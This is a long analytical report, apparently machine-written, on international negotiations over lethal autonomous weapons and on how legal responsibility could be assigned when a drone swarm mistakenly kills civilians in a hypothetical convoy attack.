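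**B: limits on scale.** The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects adequately. To that end states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously. The draft does not define an engagement. Between them the drones carry 24 bombs, so the commander's limit of four could mean very different things:

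| What "four engagements" means | Most targets attacked | Most bombs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm may drop four bombs | 4 | 4 |
| The swarm may attack four targets | 4 | 24 |
| Each drone may attack four targets | 24 | 24 |

On the last reading the limit has no effect, because no drone carries more than two bombs. Counting across the whole swarm fits the draft better. If the twelve drones are one weapon, the limit covers all their engagements together, and the commander has to anticipate their combined harm. It is still unclear whether to count targets or bombs, so a careful order would limit both, for example to four targets and two bombs on each, for a maximum of eight bombs.

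A limit on the whole swarm's attacks also requires the drones to share a count. If the limit is four and jamming splits the swarm into two halves that cannot communicate, each half may attack four targets, for a total of eight. The commander could prevent this by assigning one attack to each of four specific drones before launch. If an enemy shot down one of those drones before it attacked, the swarm would attack fewer targets, but a broken link could never raise the total above four.

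**C. The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention**, including through real-time machine learning. Swarm members reassign targets among themselves all the time, so a very strict reading would forbid the behaviour that makes them a swarm. Suppose a missile destroys drone 3 on its way to a launcher, and drone 7 takes over. The target, type of bomb and area are the same, so it would be odd to call this a new mission.

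The same handover could matter a great deal if drone 7 approaches from the other side, where a bomb that falls short would land on houses. A workable test is whether the person who made the legal assessment would have to make it again. Swapping one drone for an identical one on the same path would not require a new assessment, but switching targets from launchers to the trucks that supply them would, and so would an approach that puts new people at risk.

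Small changes can also add up, so that ten trivial reassignments bring most of the swarm's bombs to one end of the area, next to its only village. A reviewer should therefore compare the swarm's new plan with the one the commander approved, instead of judging each reassignment alone. Learning during the mission needs the same care, because if the drones update their shared picture of what a launcher looks like, an order to attack launchers can cover more vehicles than it did when the commander gave it.

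Under **measure D (timely deactivation)**, states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" matters most under jamming, because a timer that shuts the drones down after 30 minutes would satisfy the measure even though nobody could stop a mistaken attack in the tenth minute. The draft also doesn't specify whether every drone must respond to a stop order or only the swarm as a whole. The commander of an armed swarm should read the measure as requiring every drone to respond, since two drones that miss the order still have four bombs.

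**E: a defined perimeter and military objects.** The three-by-four-kilometre area is a perimeter, provided that the commander defines it by where bombs may land as well as where drones may fly. "Military objects" is a loose phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) cites this clause as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Rocket launchers qualify, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning does not, and it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a drone strikes it in the afternoon.

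On a generous reading, the twelve drones could satisfy all five measures even if no one saw a launcher before a bomb hit it. They would fail measure A if it were read as requiring a judgement on each target. Governments argued over small differences in wording because these had large consequences.

### What the governments disagree about

By 2025 most states had endorsed the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they still disagreed about its legal status (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States considered them useful for complying with the law but not legally required. India and Israel also had reservations, partly because the phrase might apply to design and deployment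 as well as use.

If human control is only a means of keeping attacks lawful, a state may replace it with any other means that does the same, such as a very accurate machine. But if human control is a requirement in itself, a swarm with nobody in control would be unlawful even if it were perfectly accurate.

In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a flexible test set by a Pentagon directive. The United States regards any single threshold as arbitrary, because a defence against incoming drones may need less real-time human input than a drone searching for targets in a city. It argues that existing law already requires judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap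 its forces against enemies who ignore such standards, and that commanders, operators and legal advisers remain accountable.

The American case is right that control over a machine does not make an attack lawful, since a commander with perfect control of a swarm can use it to massacre a village. Focusing on the link between operator and drone can also divert attention from the person who gave the order. But "good faith" is a weak test for a swarm, because the commander of the twelve drones might sincerely trust software that nobody had tested under jamming. That decision could be faulted only for a lack of "care", and the proposal as reported sets no minimum standard of care.

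The Lieber Institute's article treats the rubber-stamping of Lavender's targets as evidence against a flexible standard. That is fair, but it is also evidence against a crude control standard. Lavender's operators approved each target, so they would have satisfied a rule that required only a human decision per strike. The article proposes keeping the flexible standard and adding minimum review procedures, more explainable systems, and stricter control for high-risk functions. These changes would bring American policy closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels, although the US government would set the levels itself.

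Russia accepts the term "human control", which the United States refuses, but both positions let the government that flies the swarm decide how much control is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with humanitarian law. The delegate also said that states should decide on its forms and methods for themselves and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

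Most states want more than that. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to base negotiations on the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the middle of the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These totals measure slightly different things, and the last includes states that were only open to negotiating.

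The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for a treaty but thought it too weak. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The twelve drones could meet both rules because their target is a vehicle, although its crew might die with it. An order to find and attack "enemy fighters" in the same area would break the first rule.

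### How the September 2026 report changed the text

The chair turned the rolling text into a draft report and circulated it in July 2026. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December draft had mentioned by name. The report no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

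Paragraph 36 now held the measures on human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists them as they stood when the final week began: a responsible chain of command; limits on scale, time, space and the number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human could change the target and mission parameters; and a means of deactivation.

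Most of the damage to the text came on the last day. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats rewrote it that day in a closed meeting, without cameras or civil society observers. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations struggled to keep up, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

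The group adopted its report on 4 September. That is the official date, at least. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of the 5th. The main differences from the December draft are these:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the parts one weapon | They are "functionally integrated" | They are "operating together" |
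| The law that human control serves | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethical considerations | The chain of command gives them due regard | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
| Predictability and reliability | Not named (the July draft named them) | No reference |

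Deleting the words about predictability matters especially for swarms, because testing each drone individually does not verify the group as a whole, and those words were the clearest basis for demanding group tests. Some of that demand remains indirectly, because the measures the chair described when he presented the report depend on people being able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

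Word order may matter. In its September statement, Human Rights Watch urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Afterwards, the chair and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses the same order, a government could argue that software may exercise the control as long as a human supplies the judgment. It could use that argument to defend a swarm in which one lead drone assigns all the targets.

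The new characterisation of an autonomous weapon, in paragraph 25, covers a combination that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new phrase "operating together" is looser than the old one, "functionally integrated". The older wording would have excluded a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another node confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can change from minute to minute, so nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance. The chair said the new phrase had essentially the same meaning as the old one.

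A swarm raises this difficulty even when all its members come from one factory. If an unarmed reconnaissance drone from another unit joins the twelve and passes them a target, it may become part of the weapon for as long as it helps. A legal review that covered only the original twelve would then be out of date. The wide wording at least stops a state from claiming that each drone is harmless by itself. In practice, a state can review the kinds of machine that may join and bar the rest.

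According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out the group's understanding of paragraph 25 before the adoption. Under that understanding, whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it is capable of, not on its intended purpose or main function. So a swarm whose operators approve every target could still be an autonomous weapon if somebody can switch off the approval step.

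The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". A weapon falls within the characterisation if its software selects which members of a category to attack. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and the contrast implies that a weapon aimed at such a group falls outside the characterisation. The twelve drones fall within it because they were sent to find any launcher in the area. If their commander had first seen six launchers parked together and ordered the swarm to attack those six, the drones would probably fall outside it, even though they would still divide the launchers among themselves.

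That line is sensible in one respect, since a person has looked at the targets. It will be hard to enforce in borderline cases, because formations move, split and pick up other vehicles. Commanders will need to record which vehicles they saw, or a "specific group" could become a category during the flight.

At the same session, Turkey said that it read paragraph 36(d) as not ruling out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. By that standard, drone 7 may take over from drone 3 without new human approval. Turkey added that nothing in the text requires constant direct human control at every phase. The statement does not bind anyone else, but it is the most explicit answer any government gave on reassignment, and swarm developers will probably rely on it.

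Austria found the outcome well below its expectations but still called it a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch agreed, because the report kept the principle that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with the law. Governments still had to decide whether to turn that principle into a treaty.

### The November 2026 decision

In October, seven countries from several regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol ready by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a protocol even if all 163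 support it.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November, and a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the last two days. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

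The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, JURIST reports. The CCW's 128 parties put off that choice until the drafting is complete. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

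The Swiss description is defensible, because in more than ten years of talks the parties had never agreed to draft an instrument. But the drafters are starting from a text that leaves out predictability and ethics, and either of the states that removed them can block whatever comes next. To cover swarms, the drafters will have to define an engagement, say which changes to a mission are significant, and decide whether a human must judge each target or only the order. This work would be useful even in a non-binding text, since armies could copy the definitions into their own rules.

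States that lose patience could negotiate in another forum. Bruun and colleagues mention the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, and the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments agreed outside the UN. A treaty of that kind could require a human decision on every target. It would bind only the countries that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either of those two.

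## Assigning responsibility for an unlawful swarm attack

Suppose an army sends eight armed drones to attack enemy military trucks on a ten-kilometre stretch of valley road between 14:00 and 14:40. Their commander has marked out the area and chosen a mode in which the drones divide the targets among themselves and attack without human approval. One operator watches them and can order them to stop.

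At 14:12 the enemy shoots down drone 2, which has been following a truck, and drone 5 takes over its task. The message that drone 5 receives gives the truck's type and last position but no picture. By the time drone 5 arrives 90 seconds later, the truck has travelled another 1,350 metres and left the road. Five civilian vehicles carrying families out of the valley are now near the truck's old position. Drone 5's software scores the first of them at 0.72 for resemblance to a military truck, above the 0.70 required to attack. Drone 7 scores the same vehicle at 0.35, but in this mode only the score from the drone assigned to the target counts. Drones 6 and 8 join drone 5 in the attack, which kills eleven people.

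Three weeks earlier, the manufacturer had lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 because the drones were missing too many trucks. The army's legal reviewer had approved the older version, and only for roads without civilian traffic. Nobody ordered an attack on the convoy. Whether anyone is legally responsible for the attack depends on which body of law a court applies and what each person knew.

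### The state's responsibility

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The commander and the operator belong to the armed forces, so their conduct counts as the state's. Nobody has to prove that either meant harm, unless the obligation requires it.

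It is less clear that the attack breached an obligation, because governments disagree about honest mistakes. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction does not in itself violate humanitarian law. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even when the weapons malfunction. The American position offers limited help here, because nothing malfunctioned. The drones passed along a task, compared a score with a threshold and attacked, as their designers had intended.

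A claim against the state would be stronger if it relied on the duty of precaution. Some experts would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. If staff had warned that morning that families were leaving by the valley road, a reasonable commander might have closed the road, waited, or required approval for each attack. The order itself may also have been unlawful. Additional Protocol I forbids attackers from treating clearly separate military objectives in a populated area as a single one. If the road runs through villages, lawyers could argue over whether the rule prohibits a single order to attack any truck along ten kilometres of it.

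The manufacturer's conduct is attributed to the state if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. The army's purchase of the drones is not enough by itself. Even if the conduct is not attributed to it, the state is responsible for its own failures, such as not reviewing a new version. Another state that supplied the drones knowing that the buyer would use them unlawfully could also be responsible.

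States rarely bring claims about skipped reviews or poor training, because without an unlawful attack the omission has usually injured nobody. In the convoy case there is an injury, but a finding against the state would not settle whether any individual committed a crime.

### What the operator and commander knew

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove both the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker acts "wilfully" and the attack causes death or injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally" directing an attack against civilians, even if it harms nobody. Applied to the commander, the two treaties give these results:

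| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the drones to attack civilians | War crime | War crime |
| Was practically certain that they would | War crime | War crime |
| Saw a serious risk and accepted it | War crime on the Red Cross's reading, which some lawyers dispute | Disputed, and many scholars say no |
| Should have seen the risk but did not | No war crime | No war crime |
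| Could not have foreseen it | No war crime | No war crime |

The disputed cases matter most because few commanders will want their drones to attack civilians, but many will accept some risk of it. Bo and colleagues point out that the same reckless decision could be a war crime under one treaty but not the other.

Even a low error rate can make a mistaken attack nearly certain if the drones examine enough vehicles. Suppose tests show that the drones mistake one civilian vehicle in 50 for a military truck, that the mistakes are independent, and that each leads to an attack. If the drones examine 60 civilian vehicles during the mission, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If they examine 300, it is about 99.8%. In the second case, a commander who knows these figures is practically certain that the drones will attack civilians, but does not know which ones.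 A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore acted with intent in the law's wider sense, rather than recklessly, though it is unclear whether a court would accept near-certainty about an unidentified vehicle.

The operator did not start the attack, so the case against them would rest on their failure to stop it. Suppose the operator recognised the families on clear video, had time to send a stop order and let the attack go ahead. Lawyers have not settled whether that is equivalent to launching an unlawful attack. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from failing to act when under a duty to do so, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. If the operator was watching another drone's picture, or had too many pictures to watch, they were at most careless.

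A court might treat a commander's failure to check the target as evidence of intent to attack civilians, although the failure is not a war crime in itself. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others would treat the failure as a disciplinary or administrative offence.

### Command responsibility needs a crime by a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control. A prosecutor has to show that the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them or to report them to the competent authorities. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so command responsibility seems to avoid the difficulty of proving what the commander wanted.

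Command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Suppose a swarm attacked a convoy of families, the operator knowingly let the attack continue, and a court treated this as a war crime. Article 28 could apply if the commander had heard that the operator did the same on earlier missions and still left them at the console. If the operator never saw the convoy, there was probably no crime for the commander to prevent, even if the commander was careless in choosing the road where the swarm would operate.

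Some writers would close this gap by treating the weapon as the subordinate, so that the commander would answer for the swarm's attack as if soldiers had carried it out. But a crime requires intent or knowledge, which the law does not attribute to a machine, and the Rome Statute covers only natural persons. Governments also agreed in Geneva in 2019 that nobody should anthropomorphise these weapons. If software counted as a subordinate, a commander could try to shift part of the blame to it.

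Buchan and Tsagourias, whom Bo and colleagues cite, argue that a commander keeps effective control over a machine through constant real-time monitoring, with the ability to adjust the algorithm and abort the operation. On that view, jamming could end the commander's control just when the drones were reassigning targets. They also suggest that a commander who knows of an update that would make the weapon more accurate, but doesn't install it, could be negligent. In the convoy case, the danger came from installing an update, because it lowered the threshold. A commander's duty to keep up with the software should therefore include finding out what each update makes worse.

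*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) adapts the doctrine into a standard for designing and using autonomous weapons. Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that commanders must be able to understand a weapon's limits, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate unexpected actions. In Miller's example, an anti-tank weapon identifies targets slightly less reliably than a person. The commander confines it to stretches of road far from towns, uses it when traffic is light, and sets up roadblocks to keep civilians out. A roadblock would have saved the convoy even with the lower threshold.

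Miller adds that commanders who neglect such measures may be criminally liable. This goes further than Article 28 unless a human subordinate also committed a crime or the commander's own conduct meets the test for a war crime. The standard is more convincing as a description of commanders' duties than as a basis for convicting them. It also applies to higher levels of command, so if headquarters gave the commander an inaccurate assessment of the drones' reliability, investigators should ask what headquarters knew.

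### Designers, testers and legal reviewers

The engineer who lowered the threshold made the attack possible, and the most likely charge under the Rome Statute is aiding and abetting. That charge requires an underlying crime, so it faces the same difficulty as command responsibility. The engineer must also have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and one who only wanted the drones to miss fewer trucks did not.

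The date of the work matters too, because a war crime needs a link to an armed conflict. A prosecutor would struggle to establish that link for software written in peacetime, but could do so more easily for an update made during the war, three weeks before the attack. The prosecutor would still have to show that the update contributed substantially to the crime, and Bo and colleagues note that lawyers have long disputed how large a contribution is enough.

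Legal review is more likely to catch the problem before anyone dies. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but its own policy also requires reviews. States have agreed on few standards for these reviews and need not publish the results. They broadly accept that a modification affecting how the law applies should trigger a new review, but they have not agreed on how to identify such a modification.

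Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 should have triggered a review. At the old threshold, drone 5 would not have attacked a vehicle that scored 0.72. The reviewer should also have examined the handover message and the choice to count only one drone's score. Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute article that the Article 36 review should cover the swarm's composition rule, and that the reviewer should be able to state where a human judgement occurs in each mode. For the mode the commander chose, the reviewer would have had to state that nobody judged individual targets after launch.

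A review can also affect other people's guilt. The reviewer approved the drones only for roads without civilian traffic. If the manual repeated that limit and the commander ignored it, a court could treat this as evidence that the commander knew of the danger. If the manual omitted the limit, the commander has a reasonable defence, because users may generally assume that those before them did their work properly. Investigators should then examine the role of whoever wrote or approved the manual.

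Testers who hid a failure may have committed an offence under their own country's law. But if they tested handovers only with parked trucks because nobody asked for more, the failure lies mainly in how the army set up the tests, and it is more appropriate for the state to answer for it.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed in cases like the convoy. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns may follow rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict. Neither then has enough control to be responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

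Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that programmers are not to blame if they warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, that a commanding officer is not to blame for a choice he cannot predict or control, and that punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so using such weapons is wrong. The drones in the valley did not learn during the mission, but a swarm can create the same difficulty if nobody can predict how its members will behave together.

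Critics reply that a person who launches a weapon without being able to foresee its effects is already at fault. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS likewise prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. On this view, the commander was at fault if they knew that a drone might arrive with old information on a road that civilians used, even if they did not foresee this particular convoy. This reply places the blame on the decision to launch, but not every bad decision is a war crime. The reply also fails if testers and reviewers gave the commander good reason to believe that the swarm could handle such a road.

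Miller argues that a failure can be unforeseeable only once. After that, the army has to find the cause and prevent a repetition, as it would if a satellite-guided bomb went astray. This argument is persuasive for a single bomb with a stable design, but officials can too easily call each swarm failure new, because one attack may follow the loss of a drone and the next a change in group size. The army should therefore define the fault broadly enough to cover related cases. Defining it as "drones act on old information after a handover" would prevent more deaths than defining it as "drone 5 misidentified a vehicle at 14:13".

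Another reply relies on the state's liability. McFarland's chapter *Accountability* (2020), from a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, rejects the claim that autonomy creates an accountability gap that would make the law ineffective. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state stays responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon. The paper would treat a machine much like an organ of the state only if the machine could change its own operating rules beyond a predetermined framework. The convoy swarm could not do that, so the ordinary rule is enough. Sparrow could answer that holding a state responsible is no substitute for blaming a person who chose to kill.

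An army can also assign responsibility beforehand through an advance control directive, as Devitt proposes. Commanders would first work through the swarm's possible actions in simulation so that they understand what they are accepting responsibility for. Devitt holds that a person can be blamed only if they decide freely, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and can foresee the consequences. A signature from a commander who saw only successful trials would therefore be weak evidence that the commander met these conditions.

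Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, starts from the principle that people should be able to hold other people accountable for killings. Reed proposes "imputed accountability" to connect the legality of an attack with the people at fault for breaking the law. Such arrangements are useful if they require somebody to explain the attack, correct its causes and see that victims are compensated. They become unfair if they treat an officer as guilty of something the officer could not have known about or prevented.

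The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow's argument suggests, but part of it remains. If the commander, the operator and the engineers were all careless but none was reckless, there may be no war crime even though eleven people are dead. The same can happen when an ordinary bomb hits the wrong building because of an outdated map. A swarm makes this outcome more likely because more people can contribute to it by being slightly careless.

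### Why many contributors make a swarm harder

Bo and colleagues give four reasons why responsibility for an autonomous weapon is hard to trace. States disagree about what the law requires of its users. Its unpredictability intensifies old disputes about accidents and reckless behaviour. Many people help develop and use it. Finally, its complexity can obscure what happened, although good records may make investigation easier. Oktenli's summary of the study gives a different fourth reason, that commanders cannot foresee what the weapon will do.

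These problems also affect a single drone, but the convoy attack depended on a combination of decisions about how the group worked. A different choice on any of these four points would have prevented it:

- The manufacturer lowered the threshold to 0.70. At 0.80, drone 5 would not have attacked.
- Designers left pictures out of the handover message. With one, the software could have checked whether it had found the same truck.
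- Designers offered a mode in which one drone's score was enough, and the commander chose it. If drone 7 had also needed to reach the threshold, its score of 0.35 would have prevented the attack.
- The commander sent the swarm to a road that civilians were using. A road closed to civilians would have had no convoy.

Each decision looks defensible by itself. The engineer who changed the threshold may have assumed that other drones would check the result, while the designers of the mode may have assumed a stricter threshold. Testing the four decisions separately misses the eleven possible combinations of two or more. A single drone could have the same threshold and fly over the same road, but there would be no handover message and no score from a second drone to ignore.

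Lawyers disagree about who should make the legal judgements about using a weapon when the work is divided. Some hold that one person, usually the commander, must make them all. Others think a group can share them along the chain of command. If one person makes them, victims and courts know whom to hold responsible, but that person may depend on decisions that he or she cannot check. Sharing the judgements better reflects how the work is done, but makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else.

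A workable compromise is to hold one commander responsible for the launch and to name a separate person responsible for each decision the commander relies on. Bo and colleagues discuss the state's duty to arrange the chain of command so that lawful use is possible. If the army had assigned nobody to compare the new threshold with the old legal review, the state would be responsible for that omission, even if no individual had broken a clear instruction.

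### The evidence an investigator needs

States must investigate alleged grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, but humanitarian law does not prescribe a method. Some armies assess the results of every strike automatically. Many use administrative inquiries that can uncover organisational faults and pass suspected crimes to prosecutors. For the convoy, such an inquiry would need at least these records:

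| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The order, the map, the time limit and the chosen mode | Whether the commander allowed attacks without approval on this road |
| Every drone's pictures and scores, including those that disagreed | That drone 7 scored the vehicle at 0.35 and the rule left this out |
| The time of each sighting, handover and attack | How old the truck's position was, and how long the operator had to intervene |
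| Software versions, with the names of those who requested, made and approved changes | Who lowered the threshold, and whether anyone in the army agreed |
| Test results, the legal review and the manual | Whether the commander received the warning about civilian traffic |
| Traffic reports and the operator's screen recording | What people could have known before and during the attack |

The drones' settings can also be evidence of intent. Some experts think complex software will make intent harder to prove, while others expect the instructions users enter to make it clearer. Both can be right about the convoy, because the settings would show that the commander allowed attacks without approval, but not whether the commander knew that families were on the road.

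The log should record how a score changed, as well as its final value. Oktenli would include the features that influenced the score and any switching back and forth before it settled. If drone 5's score moved between 0.60 and 0.72 for ten seconds and the drone attacked when the score reached 0.72, the final value alone would not show how much doubt there had been.

Investigators of a swarm attack need to take particular care when comparing times recorded by different machines. Suppose the operator's console shows a stop order at 14:13:48 and drone 6 records its attack at 14:13:50. If the two clocks can differ by three seconds, an investigator cannot tell which came first. The army should check the clocks against each other before launch and record any difference.

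If drones 5, 6 and 8 destroyed themselves in the attack, their onboard logs are gone. The surviving drones should therefore keep copies of the messages and scores they received from the others. Jamming may leave gaps in these copies, and the record should mark those gaps rather than fill them with estimates.

An investigation can be unfair even when the logs are good. Critics of past military inquiries have found that recordings were missing, and that investigators preferred military sources to civilian ones and were too ready to describe systemic problems as accidents. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators usually depend on the state to share its evidence. An army could hold a complete record of the attack but release only the final score of 0.72, which investigators would interpret very differently if they could also see drone 7's 0.35.

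### When an accurate log contains false information

A complete log can show what a swarm observed and how it responded but, as Oktenli points out, it cannot by itself prove that the observations were true. For example, an enemy might have corrupted the drones' shared information until the software treated a certain type of civilian bus as a troop carrier.

Drone 7 might then have scored the first vehicle in the convoy at 0.90 instead of 0.35. All the drones would agree, and their scores would be steady. A digital seal would correctly show that nobody had altered the log, because the false information was already there when the drones recorded it.

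An investigator therefore needs evidence from outside the swarm, such as satellite images, wreckage, survivors' phones and the accounts of people who saw the convoy leave. The drones' original pictures can also help if the enemy corrupted only the shared map or the labels.

Oktenli treats protecting the integrity of this information as a separate duty from keeping consistent records. Somebody has to know where each source came from, when it was last checked, and who can remove it. If that person had reported suspicious labels a week before the attack and the commander had used them anyway, the enemy's deception would be a poor excuse for the commander. The case against the commander would be much weaker if the deception had passed every reasonable check.

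### What to settle before launch

An army can make most of these assignments before it knows where it will use the swarm. Section V of the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS deals with responsibility, and covers some of them better than others:

| What to assign | Who could hold the job in the convoy case | What section V provides |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to launch | The commander, who signs for the area, the mode and the known error rates | A responsible chain of human command and individual accountability, without naming a position |
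| Changes to the software | An army officer who approves each update and decides whether it needs a new legal review | Responsibility across the weapon's whole life cycle, without mentioning updates |
| Supervision | The operator, with a written order stating when to stop the attack | Understandable displays, instructions and training |
| The shared information | An intelligence officer who can withdraw a doubtful source | Nothing specific |
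| The records | An officer outside the unit who secures them after every attack | Nothing specific |
| The investigation | An investigator who does not report to the commander | Effective internal investigation, reporting and action |
| Compensation | A named office in the defence ministry | Nothing specific |

Section IV of the draft partly fills the gap on updates by asking states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Lowering the threshold would be such a change.

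Under section V, states "must" ensure individual accountability and effective internal mechanisms for investigation, but only "should" provide understandable displays, guidance and training. An army could therefore have a duty to investigate an operator's mistake but a weaker commitment to give that operator an understandable display.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the measures on displays and training because they help users understand the weapon, and argued that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is true of the commander and the operator, who can fairly be blamed only if they had real influence over the attack, but not always of the state, which can owe compensation even when its officers have lost control of the swarm.

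The September 2026 report has superseded section V, but an army can still use that section as a minimum and add the missing assignments to its own rules. Each person named needs the authority to do the job. For example, the officer who approves updates must be able to ground the drones if the manufacturer changes the threshold and nobody has repeated the legal review.

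## Why decentralised control is not democratic control

An army can name a responsible officer for every part of a swarm and still be accountable to nobody outside itself. Those officers may serve a parliament, a junta or a single ruler, however the swarm divides its work. This is easy to miss because a leaderless swarm whose members vote sounds more democratic than one that takes orders from a control room.

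### Four combinations

Who works out each machine's next move is one matter, and whether the public can correct or remove the people who set the machines' task is another. Any answer to one can go with any answer to the other:

| | The people in charge answer to elected representatives | The people in charge answer to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Members follow local rules | A search swarm whose limits a minister sets and must defend in parliament | A guard swarm whose drones spread out around any large crowd, under rules that one ruler wrote and can change alone |
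| A central controller assigns every move | An air-defence group run from one command post on an elected government's orders | A dictator's drones, each flying a route that the palace has chosen |

Suppose a drone swarm guards a ruler, with no lead drone and no one steering it. If protesters bring one drone down, its neighbours close the gap. The ruler still wrote the swarm's rules and holds its credentials, and voters cannot remove the ruler. Decentralised execution even protects the ruler, because opponents have no central controller to capture.

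Human armies have also combined decentralised and centralised control with different forms of government. The Prussian army began giving officers an aim and letting them choose how to reach it. The Wehrmacht used this method under a dictatorship, and today's German army uses it under an elected government that needs parliament's consent to send armed troops abroad. American nuclear forces are highly centralised, because only the president can order their use and the launch crews have no say in the target. The president is an elected civilian whom voters can replace, but that accountability is too slow to stop a launch that takes minutes.

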